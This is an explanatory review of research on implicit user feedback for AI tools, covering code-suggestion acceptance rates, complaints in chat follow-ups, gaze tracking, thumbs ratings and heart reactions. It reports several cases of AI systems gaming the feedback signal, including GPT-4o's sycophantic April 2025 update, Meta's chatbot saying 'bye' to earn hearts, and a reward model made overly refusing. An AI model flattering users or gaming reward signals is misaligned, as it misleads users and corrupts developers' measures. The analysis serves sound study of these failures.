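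An A/B test balances most of these influences, but comparisons over time or between products do not. Suppose beginners accept 35% of suggestions, experienced programmers accept 20%, and every user sees the same number of suggestions. If the share of beginners among a tool's users grows from 20% to 50%, the acceptance rate rises from 23% to 27.5% without any change in the tool.

Comparing programming languages is just as difficult. Schrijver's master's thesis at TU Delft, *Beyond Acceptance Rates*, used logs from the code editor company JetBrains. It compared how often users accepted suggestions in Java, Python and TypeScript with GPT-3.5's score in each language on the CrossCodeEval benchmark. Java came first on both, but Python came second on the benchmark and last in acceptance. Schrijver concludes that there is no clear relationship between the two.

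With only three languages, one pair in swapped order is weak evidence for or against a correlation. JetBrains had not disclosed which model its assistant used, so GPT-3.5 was a guess. The benchmark also measured how closely the output matched the original code, so correct code written differently would have scored poorly.

The thesis also compares the tool with a simpler one from JetBrains, which used a smaller model and completed only one line at a time. Users accepted the simpler tool's suggestions more often in most languages, and almost twice as often in Python. Either it chose better moments to make suggestions, or people more readily accept a single line that they can check at a glance. Neither explanation means that it contributed more to the finished program.

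### How to raise the rate by showing less

Each suggestion costs the programmer a moment's attention, so a good tool should hold back those that are unlikely to help. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues derive a rule for this. A suggestion is worth showing only if

probability of acceptance > (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Writing time is how long the programmer would need to write the code alone, and editing time is how long it takes to fix an accepted suggestion. Suppose that writing takes 30 seconds, editing 5 and checking 3, and that nobody has to wait. Each suggestion shown then takes 3 seconds to check and saves 25 seconds if accepted, so the threshold is 3 / 25, or 12%.

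Suppose the tool could show 1,000 suggestions in a week. Of these, 200 have a 60% chance of acceptance, 400 have a 20% chance and 400 have a 5% chance.

| What the tool shows | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 220 | 22% | 42 minutes |
| Only suggestions above the 12% threshold | 600 | 200 | 33% | 53 minutes |
| Only the 200 safest suggestions | 200 | 120 | 60% | 40 minutes |
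| Suggestions above the threshold, each split in two | 800 | 400 | 50% | 43 minutes |

The first filter raises the acceptance rate and saves time because it removes interruptions from suggestions that are rarely accepted. The stricter filter almost doubles the rate again but saves less time than showing every suggestion.

The last row uses a trick that Ziegler and colleagues warn about. The tool offers the first half of each suggestion and shows the second half only if the programmer accepts the first. Each of the 200 acceptances becomes two, while the 400 rejections stay the same. The programmer gets the same code as in the second row but has to check 200 more times. If each check still takes three seconds, the extra checks add ten minutes.

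The effect of real filters is harder to judge. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues estimate that if Copilot had hidden the 53% of suggestions that their model rated least promising, the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%. Programmers had rejected 91.3% of those suggestions. The researchers say the estimate is probably too high.

The reported acceptance rate with the filter is too high, partly because of an error in the researchers' formula. Programmers accepted 225 of 1,000 suggestions. The filter would have hidden 529 suggestions, including 46 of the accepted ones, but the formula subtracts only about 10 acceptances. Subtracting all 46 leaves 179 acceptances out of 471, or 38%. The filter would therefore have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 38%, while hiding about a fifth of the accepted suggestions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time the hidden suggestions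 would have wasted or saved, which the researchers could not estimate reliably from the logs.

GitHub built a minimal version of this method into Copilot and has reported that such filters increase the acceptance rate. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues point out that a user study would be needed to show that the filters also make programmers more productive.

De Moor and colleagues reported A/B tests of JetBrains's own filters for code suggestions. Compared with the unfiltered tool, filtering raised the acceptance rate by 47% in Java, 33% in Python and 48% in Kotlin, but the share of all code that came from completions fell by 10%, 14% and 14%, respectively. None of these falls was statistically significant, since each test had fewer than 300 users. In a larger test, with about 3,500 users, a model that decides whether to generate a suggestion at all raised acceptance by 2.7% and lowered the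 share of completed code by 2.4%. Both changes were significant.

The filters may still have helped, since users in Java explicitly dismissed 37% fewer of the suggestions they saw, which points to fewer annoying interruptions. But JetBrains did not measure task time or code quality, so the results show only that acceptance and the tool's contribution can move in opposite directions.

Some developers of these tools prefer to measure the amount of accepted code. *The Golden Metrics*, a post by Nick for Codeium, a competitor of Copilot, proposes characters per opportunity, which is the number of accepted characters divided by the number of times the tool could have made a suggestion. Hiding or splitting suggestions doesn't raise this figure. Codeium once trained a larger model that raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points, but it was so slow that programmers had often moved on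 before the suggestion appeared. Characters per opportunity fell, and the company worked on speed before claiming an improvement.

The measure ignores the time people spend on suggestions they reject. In the made-up week, if an accepted suggestion has 50 characters, showing every suggestion scores 11 characters per opportunity, while the filter that saves the most time scores 10. Nick says that the measure can't be gamed, but a tool could also score higher by writing long-winded code that people accept and later cut.

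Users also seem to care less about this measure. In GitHub's survey, accepted characters per opportunity correlated at 0.19 with how productive users felt, compared with 0.24 for the acceptance rate. Nick suggests this is because people get a small thrill each time they press tab. He thinks it is reasonable to give up a few characters for a much higher acceptance rate, since customers judge a tool partly by how it feels.

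The preference for short suggestions can become stronger when a tool chooses what to suggest by how likely users are to accept it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues trained a model on Copilot's logs to predict acceptance, then used it to score versions of the correct HumanEval solutions cut to different lengths. For a solution reading `return np.mean(x)`, the versions ranged from the single word `return` to the whole line. When the model was given the task description and at least the first line of the solution, the highest-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in more than 60 of the 164 problems. In at least 40, it was the first word or symbol alone.

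Part of this preference may come from the training data, because the model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, and many of those may have been short. The preference is also to be expected because the first word of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution, even though accepting it saves hardly any typing.

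## Follow-up messages and reading behaviour in chatbot conversations

Chatbot users often explain why they reject an answer, whereas a programmer can reject a code suggestion by continuing to type, without giving a reason. A user who replies that they meant the river Jordan, not the country, is both judging the previous answer and correcting it. Such messages often point to real faults. Whether they help developers train a better chatbot is less clear, because most studies of that question rely on LLM judges, which make systematic errors.

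### Finding a verdict in the next message

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted user feedback into four kinds of complaint and one kind of praise, categories that Liu and colleagues later adopted. They read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a site where people try out and compare chatbots, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Users rephrased their request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, supplied a correction 18 times, said only that the answer was wrong 13 times, and thanked or praised the chatbot nine times.

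To search a million conversations, the team gave a language model a description and an example of each of the five feedback types, followed by a whole conversation. The model had to quote any feedback from the user and name its type. A script discarded any quotation that did not appear in the conversation. On the hand-labelled sample, the model returned 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, so it missed 43 of the 101 real cases.

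Many of the model's errors were debatable. One user asked how the chatbot worked, got a general explanation and then asked whether they could build it on their own computer. The model treated this follow-up as a sign that the explanation had left something out, while the human annotator considered it a new question. People also disagree about which messages count as feedback. Two annotators who looked for feedback in the same conversations reached a kappa of 0.65.

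Estimates of how common feedback is in follow-up messages vary. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a log of about a million ChatGPT conversations, and counted 17% as complaints and 1% as praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a different model and different categories on the same log. Its figures come to 43% repeated or revised requests and 2% praise when the first message of each conversation is excluded.

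Praise is rare in every count, so developers learn mostly from complaints. But the lack of a complaint is weak evidence that an answer was good. In 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators found 48 errors but only 11 cases of user feedback.

### Long replies and cheerful replies

Some earlier work measured simpler properties of the user's reply. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million user messages to BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. They tried several definitions of a good chatbot message, such as one that received any reply, a reply of at least 20 words, or a reply that sounded joyful and had at least five words. For each definition, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a message would count as good. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate messages, and the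 classifier selected the highest-scoring one.

Crowd workers compared the new version with ordinary BlenderBot. The lead in the table is the share of these comparisons that the new version won, minus the share it lost. A language model counted the controversial and unfriendly messages.

| Signal | Lead (percentage points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
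| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Joyful reply of at least five words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues suspect that selecting chatbot messages likely to get a reply favoured provocative ones, since people tend to answer them. A long reply can also be a tirade. The version that crowd workers liked best was unfriendly more often than ordinary BlenderBot, which the preference score alone would not have shown.

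These differences come from 200 messages per version. Controversial messages rose from 34 to 49 when the classifier selected for any reply, and a rise that large would occur by chance about one time in 15 if the samples were independent. The evidence is stronger for the drop from 34 to 17 when the classifier selected for joyful replies. The leads are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers collected a second hundred comparisons only for signals that had done well in the first hundred.

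Pang and colleagues had hoped to use GPT-3.5 to compare the messages. To check its accuracy, they judged 200 pairs themselves. GPT-3.5 agreed with them on only 64.5% of the pairs, while the majority vote of five crowd workers agreed with them on 86%. However, GPT-3.5 and the crowd workers roughly agreed about which versions were better on average.

### When people complain, and about what

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern using an automatic count. Revised requests made up 83% of messages after the fifth turn, presumably because satisfied users had left by then.

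The 2024 study had already found feedback in all 75 LMSYS conversations, so they can't show how common feedback is in general. They are more useful for showing where in a conversation it occurs.

Feedback also depends on the user's prompt. Liu and colleagues had prompts scored from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including how specific they were and how much expertise they required. On LMSYS, the average score was 0.31 for random prompts, 0.23 for prompts that led to complaints and 0.18 for prompts that led to praise. A vague request makes a disappointing answer more likely, whichever chatbot replies. A product whose users write vaguer prompts may therefore collect more complaints without being worse.

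WildChat showed no such pattern, with averages of 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33. People used it for everyday tasks, while many LMSYS users were testing the chatbots, so the link between poor prompts and feedback may occur only on sites where many users are testing chatbots.

Users may also complain because the chatbot rightly refused a request. This was uncommon, since refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every group, but a few such complaints can do a lot of damage in training. Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages to train a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. Before training it, they had a language model look for complaints about justified refusals, and it corrected 572 of roughly 186,000 labels. The resulting reward model preferred a refusal to an unsafe answer in 90% of test pairs, compared with 29% for a version trained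 without the correction.

The correction also made the reward model worse on harmless requests, where it chose the helpful answer in 72% of pairs, down from 97%.

### Training on what users complained about

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps train a chatbot. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. In one version it received only the request, and in the other it also received the original answer and the complaint. They trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each run.

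GPT-4 graded the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat conversations. The two benchmarks use different scales.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
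| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To the same requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. With LMSYS conversations, the gain on MT-Bench was smaller and appeared only for Vicuna, and both models again scored lower on WildBench. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, regardless of which requests were used.

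A simpler method trained the models towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had complained about, without using the content of the feedback. This lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS data.

One likely reason for the poor WildBench results is that complaints often add requirements that were not in the original request. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the improved answer is a vegan recipe. Liu and colleagues trained the models to give the improved answer to the first request, which didn't mention the new requirement. This could teach a model to add things nobody asked for, which would do the most harm on WildBench, where the requests are already detailed. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

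The detector that selected the complaints was also weak. In one test on the hand-labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found 36% of all feedback messages. In another, only 30% of the messages it marked as complaints were complaints. These results are hard to reconcile, but either implies that many ordinary messages entered the training data as complaints. Some of the noise that Liu and colleagues attribute to users may therefore come from the detector.

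They also had a reward model compare GPT-4o-mini's two answers directly. On WildChat, it preferred the answer that used the complaint in 44% of cases when it was given the complaint, and in 9% when it was given only the original request. The figures for LMSYS were 48% and 19%.

Earlier results gave reason to doubt the reward model that Liu and colleagues used. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained small models on answers that users had praised and compared them with the same models without this training. A human annotator preferred the trained version in 69% of comparisons for the smallest model and 81.5% for the next larger one. That reward model scored the trained version higher in 48% and 60% of comparisons, and another reward model did so in 31% and 38%. Only one person made the human judgments, but the gap is large.

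### The case against the judges

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who also wrote the 2024 study, replied to Liu and colleagues in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that feedback does improve answers and that LLM judges fail to notice the improvement. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise the answers, once with the complaint in view and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the complaint and decided whether each revision had resolved the issue. It also chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

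| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved the issue, with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Resolved the issue, without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Judge preferred the revision with feedback | 33% | 35% |
| Judge preferred the revision without feedback | 55% | 52% |

Some of these choices might have been justified, because a revision written without the feedback can also fix the problem and improve other parts of the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at the cases in which only the revision written with the feedback resolved the issue. The judge preferred that revision in 34% of the 215 cases for the large model and 54% of the 274 cases for the small one.

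They also ran a version with known errors, in which they had a model plant an error in each of the answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a necessary step. Simulated users then pointed out the error. The large model corrected 96% of the errors with this feedback and 86% without it. The small model corrected 81% with it and 49% without it. Just telling the small model that the answer was wrong raised its rate to about 60%, so part of the benefit comes from knowing that there is an error.

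The judge preferred the revision with feedback in 55% of the large model's cases and 81% of the small model's when only that revision had removed the planted error. Yet the same judge picked the intact original over the damaged copy at least 96% of the time, so it could evidently detect most of these errors when the texts were otherwise identical. It did worse when the revisions also differed in wording and layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions without feedback contained a larger share of purely stylistic changes.

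Their explanation is that a model has trouble recognising a correction it could not have made itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. Gemini chose correctly in 88% of cases when it could fix the planted error without help, and in 72% when it had needed feedback. This fits the explanation, but some errors may simply be harder for any judge to see.

### How well the reply holds up

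The weakest part of the reply is its measure of success. A language model also labelled whether each revision had resolved the issue, and on real conversations its labels agreed poorly with human annotators' labels (κ = 0.24, from 63 revisions). Agreement was much higher on the planted errors (κ = 0.81).

These errors matter most in the cases where only one revision succeeded, because the model's verdicts define that group. Suppose that the humans and the model call the same share f of revisions unresolved. The definition of kappa then gives the share of the model's "unresolved" verdicts that the humans would confirm:

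share confirmed = f + κ × (1 − f)

Without feedback, the large model left 30% of real issues unresolved, so humans would confirm only about 47% of those verdicts (0.30 + 0.24 × 0.70). In the other cases, humans would say that the revision without feedback had also solved the problem, so the judge was not clearly wrong to prefer it. For the small model, the "resolved" verdicts are the doubtful ones, and the same calculation suggests that humans would confirm about 64% of those with feedback. These estimates are rough because kappa is based on only 63 revisions and may differ between the two models. But they mean that the 34% and 54% figures can't be used as error rates for the judge.

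The planted errors provide firmer evidence. Humans would confirm about 84% of the "unresolved" verdicts on the revisions the large model made there without feedback. The judge failed to prefer the supposedly better revision in 45% of the decisive cases. Even if it was right in all of the 16% where the verdict is doubtful, it was wrong in more than a quarter of the decisive cases. The bias against feedback therefore seems real, but smaller than the results from real conversations suggest.

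A revision can also resolve the user's complaint without being a better answer. The model that checked the revisions judged whether each one had addressed the complaint, which the revision with feedback had been written to do. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken, a revision changed to agree with the user could count as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the revisions directly, but the answers were too long and covered too many specialist subjects, and the annotators could not rule out that the revisions had introduced new errors.

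The real complaints were also filtered. A language model first removed feedback that reflected one person's wishes, such as the request for a vegan recipe, and kept the 47.9% that it classified as relevant to anyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these decisions. The results therefore describe the more useful half of the feedback. Liu and colleagues did not filter theirs this way, and their conclusion that raw feedback is noisy fits the finding that about half of it applies only to the person who wrote it.

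Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train a model on them, so they have not shown that biased judges caused the poor WildBench results. An LLM judge also graded MT-Bench, where training on complaints usually helped, so a general bias against feedback can't explain both results.

### Complaints that pass a filter

Jin and colleagues got better training results from WildChat. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer answers revised in response to complaints over the original answers. OpenAI's o3, judging as if it were the user, preferred the starting model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones in 32.5% of cases. This rose to 52.0% after training on the revised answers, and to 46.3% when the model wrote the new training answers without seeing the complaints. So about 14 of the 20 points gained did not depend on what users had said.

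Ten people also compared answers and preferred the model trained with complaints to the starting model 72.6% of the time. They did not compare the model trained with complaints to the one trained on answers written from scratch, so we can't tell from their votes whether the complaints helped.

The gains depended on filtering the data with a reward model, which included dropping any revision that scored lower than the original answer. Jin and colleagues report an improvement of 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without, and conclude that much of the feedback is harmful or inconsistent. But if LLM judges overlook some genuine corrections, the filter will also have removed revisions worth keeping.

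Peng and colleagues provide a more independent test, because some of their reward model's benchmarks contain answers known to be right or wrong. On a measure of factual correctness, the model trained on follow-up messages scored 65.6%, compared with 64.4% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On pairs designed to mislead judges who favour length or style, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8%. It did slightly worse than the best conventional model at predicting human preferences, scoring 62.5% compared with 64.6%.

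This suggests that users' replies contain information about correctness. But Peng and colleagues built their reward model on a newer language model than its competitors used, which may account for part of the lead. Training the same model on shuffled labels, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with eBay's star ratings, would have shown how much the users' replies contributed.

### Mouse movements and gaze

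Most people don't complain or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they all have to read the answer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested whether the way people read reveals which answer they like. They collected 1,336 questions from 59 crowd workers and recorded the workers' mouse movements and, by webcam, roughly where they were looking. For 695 of the questions, the workers saw answers from two chatbots side by side and said which they preferred.

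Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. For long answers, the mouse followed the gaze closely because the workers had to scroll. A model given only the text of the question and answers predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Mouse data without gaze data gave 63%, and gaze data without mouse data gave 61%.

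The 64% is probably a little too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features from all the data, including the questions they then used to test the predictions. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. Some features also covered the moments when workers were marking their preference, which ordinary chatbot users don't do.

The researchers tested predictions against the workers' own preferences, and no expert checked the answers. They had deliberately offered topics that people had probably heard of but did not know well. A worker could therefore read a wrong answer to the end and prefer it to a correct one, and the prediction would still count as accurate. The study shows that reading behaviour reflects which answers people prefer, but it did not test whether reading behaviour also reflects which answers are correct.

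Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone improved the average score by 0.12, and predictions from text and mouse data improved it by 0.35. Predictions from text, mouse and gaze data were the most accurate but improved it by only 0.19. Training on the workers' stated preferences improved the score by 0.11. The researchers attribute this result to their training method, which could give more weight to confident predictions but had no measure of confidence for the stated preferences.

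In a small experiment to check the LLM judge, crowd workers searched the web for factual errors in one model's answers to 30 prompts. The workers preferred the answers from the version trained with mouse and gaze data in 50% of comparisons and those from the version without this training in 37%. With about 60 votes, that difference could easily be chance, although the workers' overall ratings favoured the trained version more clearly. Ratings by two workers who read the same answers correlated at only 0.25.

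## Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users can also rate an answer directly, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on these ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, although users had liked it in tests. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, but other research has found that people tend to rate chatbots highly for taking their side, even when that may harm them.

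Excessive flattery and agreement of this kind is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It can be factual, as when a chatbot agrees with a user that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, add a second kind, social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts the user but still flatters them. Social sycophancy is harder to detect because there is often no fact to check.

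### An update that users liked

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of users.

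OpenAI checked the new model in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

The company released the model despite the testers' unease because the numbers were favourable and users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

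The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same signal, users' thumbs ratings. It also measured which of two side-by-side answers people preferred and how much they used the product. If training had taught the model to please users at the expense of good advice, all three measures could still have improved, much as revenue rose when Bing showed faulty results.

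The staff testers' assessments were the closest thing to an expert judgment, but they were also weak evidence. Nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI published no scores from their tests, so the extent of their disagreement with users can't be calculated.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

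User feedback helped both to hide the update's sycophancy and to expose it. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who enjoys one flattering answer may be irritated by the twentieth. The ratings may also have missed the problem because an average can stay high when a minority of users have a very bad experience. After a public release, those users can describe what happened.

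OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let volunteers try some models early. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good. In its later report on GPT-5, OpenAI said it had made significant advances in minimising sycophancy.

### How much the thumbs contributed

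In the first of its two posts, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. It believed these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

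Some accounts are more definite about the cause than OpenAI's second post. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The article omits the other changes and the uncertainty in the second post.

To isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same update with and without the new reward and compare the results. Its posts don't report such a comparison or give the weight of the thumbs reward. The available evidence suggests that the ratings probably contributed to the update's problems, but it doesn't show whether the update would have been acceptable without them.

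It is also unclear how new the practice was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the update to be the first with an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But in its first post, OpenAI described these ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models. Both accounts can be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way. Lowe considered any use of such data risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

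### How training can reverse a good signal

Users can tell immediately whether an answer pleases them, but they often can't tell whether it is correct or good for them. Someone who asks about a medical symptom or a business plan may not find out for months. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also doesn't record the user's reason, unlike a follow-up message explaining what was wrong.

OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so ratings can be a useful signal before training. But training changes which answers users see. In this made-up example, people ask a chatbot about their plans, and its answers fall into four groups. Users rate each group the same way before and after training.

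| Answer | Thumbs-up rate | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and friendly | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Sound but blunt | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Unsound and blunt | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| Unsound but flattering | 95% | 5% | 40% |

Before training, 83% of ratings for sound answers are positive, compared with 39% for unsound ones. A developer who compared the ratings with expert judgments at this point would conclude that they were a good signal of quality. After training, the figures are 90% for sound answers and 95% for unsound ones. Overall approval rises from 74% to 92%, while the share of sound answers falls from 80% to 60%.

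The correlation between thumbs-up ratings and expert judgments has reversed, even though users haven't changed their standards. Flattering but unsound answers were too rare to matter when the developer tested the ratings, but training made them common. Developers therefore need to compare ratings with expert judgments before training and again on the trained model's answers.

Other rewards can prevent this outcome. A strong enough penalty for unsound advice would remove the last group from the table, and the remaining ratings would favour friendly, sound answers. According to OpenAI, its main reward signal had prevented this outcome until the April update weakened that signal's influence.

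### Heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that companies should train chatbots on their users' ratings. Developers usually train on the preferences of paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and these annotators may not want what ordinary users want.

They used heart reactions, which people can attach to answers from Meta's chatbot. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart. Dislikes were similarly rare in the Chinese logs described earlier. An answer without a heart isn't necessarily bad, since most users never react to an answer they like.

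Hearts had some connection to long-term satisfaction. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of answers on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

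The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart reaction. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the answer with the heart higher 85% of the time. They then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to collect hearts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions in A/B tests. These results are impressive for such a rare signal, but they don't show that hearts reflected quality.

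Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million real prompts. The helpfulness score (higher is better) came from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, so it was a prediction of expert judgment.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
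|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted helpfulness | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The smaller gain is uncertain even with a million prompts per version. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the true interval is probably wider because one person can write many prompts.

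Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but their own results show a decline in both. They report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Percentages mean little here, because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. Under the formula normally used to train these models, the chance that an expert prefers one answer depends on the difference d between the two scores:

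P(prefers the higher-scoring answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the published scores are on this scale, experts would prefer a typical answer from the original version to one from the moderate version about 52% of the time, and to one from the aggressive version about 56% of the time. The loss is real, but smaller than "16%" makes it sound.

The rise in goodbyes shows how training can weaken a signal. Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and the most heavily trained version sometimes did so repeatedly when the user had given no sign of leaving. After training, a goodbye could cut a conversation short instead of marking the end of a good one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

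Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. The model that predicted hearts distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. They recommend combining it with separate checks for factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where facts matter less but bad advice can still do harm.

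### Approval of potentially harmful conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by Anthropic researchers and two outside colleagues, compares Claude users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a separate assessment of harm. The researchers sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone less in control of their life: Claude might confirm a false belief, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message to a romantic partner.

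The independent standard was another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that confused mild with moderate cases would still pass it, and the study's main comparison depends on telling those two levels apart.

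Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true for all three kinds and across subjects such as health and relationships. Users therefore don't seem to have penalised the behaviour that worried the researchers.

A conversation can have the potential for harm without harming the user. Someone who asks for a difficult message to a relative and gets a good one has reason to approve, even if they let Claude do all the writing. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

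The researchers therefore looked separately for signs that harm had occurred. When users appeared to have adopted a false belief, approval was still above average. When they had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs, approval was well below average. This contrast is partly due to the method, because the signs of the latter kinds of harm often included expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to rate it highly. Users who have been misled, for example into believing in a conspiracy, don't know that anything went wrong, so thumbs ratings can reflect only the harm that users notice.

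These problems are much rarer in general use than a reader might infer from the ratings. Among 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A chatbot's overall approval rate could therefore mostly reflect how well it writes code, even if users also give high ratings to bad personal advice.

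The study also tested a preference model, a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful replies, generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model choose the best. Its choices were about as likely to be harmful as answers picked at random. It didn't show the users' apparent preference for harmful answers, or counteract that preference. The model that labelled the answers was inconsistent, so the study may have missed a small effect in either direction.

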